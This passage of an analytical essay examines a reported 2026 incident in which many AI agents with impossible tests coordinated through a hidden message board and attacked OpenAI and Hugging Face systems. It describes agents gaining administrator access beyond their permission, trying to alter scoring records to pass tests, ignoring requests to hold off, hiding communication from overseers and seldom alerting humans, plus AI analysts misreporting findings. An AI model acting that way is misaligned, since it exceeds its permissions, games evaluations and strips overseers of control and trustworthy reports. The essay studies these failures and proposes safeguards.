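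The group was also less unified than one agent would be. Agents ignored requests to hold off, overwrote each other's work and impersonated one another by mistake. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. At other times the group's rules worked. An agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first dropped the idea. The board is probably the best candidate so far for a collective agent made up of advanced AI systems. But an observer can predict most of what happened just as well by considering what many similar agents with the same problem would do once they could talk, without treating the board as a single agent.

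### A civilization or a security failure

The most alarming conclusion came from Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, who wrote that compared with incidents six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (quoted in Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI*, 2026). She wasn't sure that people would get another warning. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage to swap it.

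The evidence strongly supports Cotra's comparison as a claim about how far the agents went. A takeover would also require agents that pursued lasting control, and these were mostly trying to pass a test. They made little effort to hide from people, and their attempts to alter records were aimed at the scorer they imagined. This is only partly reassuring, because agents with another aim could use the same skills, and none of these agents alerted a human.

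Others emphasized the agents' social behavior. Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, was struck by their focus on collective effort over individual goals, and METR's David Rein, who didn't work on the report, called them a "mini-society", according to Mother Jones. *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) describes a group with its own identity, dialect and hierarchy. The Dwarkesh Podcast described three successive "secret AI civilizations", each emerging from the remains of the one before. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport questions this language and remarks that a swarm is somehow scarier than a single entity.

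The writer Venkatesh Rao describes the opposite view, held by security skeptics, that this was an ordinary failure involving badly isolated software, exposed credentials and excessive privileges. Those failures were real, and the attack would have been much harder without them. But they explain how the agents got in, not why hundreds of them tried.

Several papers take positions in between. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the incident as a contagion in which one agent's decision creates an unsafe seed, contact with it changes other agents' behavior, and repeated exchanges sustain the affected group. The paper does not settle how the agents first converged on a board. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction study, describes the incident as a chain of separate misbehaviors, some of them minor, that added up over many thousands of runs. *Mean field games as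 a tool for AI safety* (2026) uses a branch of mathematics in which each member of a large population responds to the population's average behavior. It warns that the combined behavior "need not resemble anything an individual was trained toward".

All of these models are compatible with agents having goals, because a goal can itself spread by contagion. If agents pick up an aim from the board and then find their own ways to pursue it, the aim has spread as a cascade, and many agents now share it.

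The agents' own vocabulary makes it harder to tell cascades from intentions. Heider and Simmel's students made up a story about silent shapes, but these agents wrote their own, using words like "swarm" and "collective". CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* quotes an engineer who found their language "cult like". *When Models Identify as a Swarm* argues that such words deserve attention because a language model's picture of itself can affect what it does, and notes that people associate swarms with stupid or destructive behavior as well as with collective intelligence. But the words are not conclusive evidence of what an agent will do. One agent wrote "We should obey collective" and then tried to postpone the experiment it had agreed to.

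### What the investigators could check

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They said the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it. They could not run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. An attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13, fell outside the period. They also acknowledged that wanting companies to keep inviting outside researchers affected some judgment calls during editing.

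The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions, many of them millions of words long, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the remaining 5% or so of the agents on the board, and wrote well over a thousand pages. In one case an analyst missed a large amount of data, and in another it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. The investigators had no time to check the classification of motives in detail, so the figures in the table above are approximate.

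Wijk and colleagues found that when GPT-5.6 Sol analyzed an agent's record, it often adopted that agent's point of view. They worried that this made the agents' motives look better and their coordination look more impressive than they were. An analyst that takes an agent's talk of teams and owners at face value will find more organization than one that checks whether other agents followed the orders. The investigators also couldn't rule out that the analysts had lied, though they noticed no case of it.

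The counts of agents and messages don't depend much on such judgments, and the investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in their records. How far the agents acted as a group with a purpose is less certain.

### The cost of each mistake

Somebody who mistakes a feedback loop for an agent may try to punish it or bargain with it, but a loop can't respond to threats or offers. A fine would not have changed the book bots' multipliers until a person noticed the fine and rewrote them. Punishment can also draw attention away from the loop. People who think Navinder Sarao's orders contributed little to the flash crash could accept that he deserved his fraud conviction and still say that it made another crash no less likely.

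Bargaining requires a partner that can keep a promise. Leech and Fraser think that how far the July agents went is a strong argument for "voluntary alignment", which includes making deals with AI systems. A deal with one agent might work, such as giving it credit for reporting that its task is impossible. A deal with the board would have been harder because its members came and went within days, no agent could commit the others, and new agents could start another board without knowing about the agreement.

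The opposite mistake is to treat agents that adapt as a cascade that only needs damping. OpenAI's outage on July 4 looked like an overloaded service. The company did open a security investigation and fix the flaw that had given agents administrator access, but according to TechRadar, the people in charge didn't spot the agents' message board. They rebuilt the service, and agents were soon using it to communicate again. Cotra told Axios that focusing only on the security of test environments is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. Damping still gives people time to respond, as it did when Hugging Face revoked access, but they may take the quiet afterward as a sign that the problem is over.

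Which mistake is worse depends on the case. Suppose that mistaking an adaptive group for a loop would cost $100 million, while mistaking a loop for an adaptive group would waste $5 million on extra investigation. Preparing for an adaptive group then makes sense if the probability of one is above about 5% (5 ÷ 105). But in a scenario like Critch's Flash War, a government that mistakes a malfunction for a deliberate attack may start a war. If that mistake would be five times as bad as missing a real attack, the government should be more than 83% sure (5 ÷ 6) that the attack is deliberate before it retaliates.

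Some precautions don't require anyone to decide whether the behavior was a cascade or an intention. Many of the July agents went looking for help because their tests were broken. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and some saw no easy way to do it. If OpenAI had removed the impossible tasks, or given agents a way to report them without failing, fewer agents would have had a reason to start or join a board.
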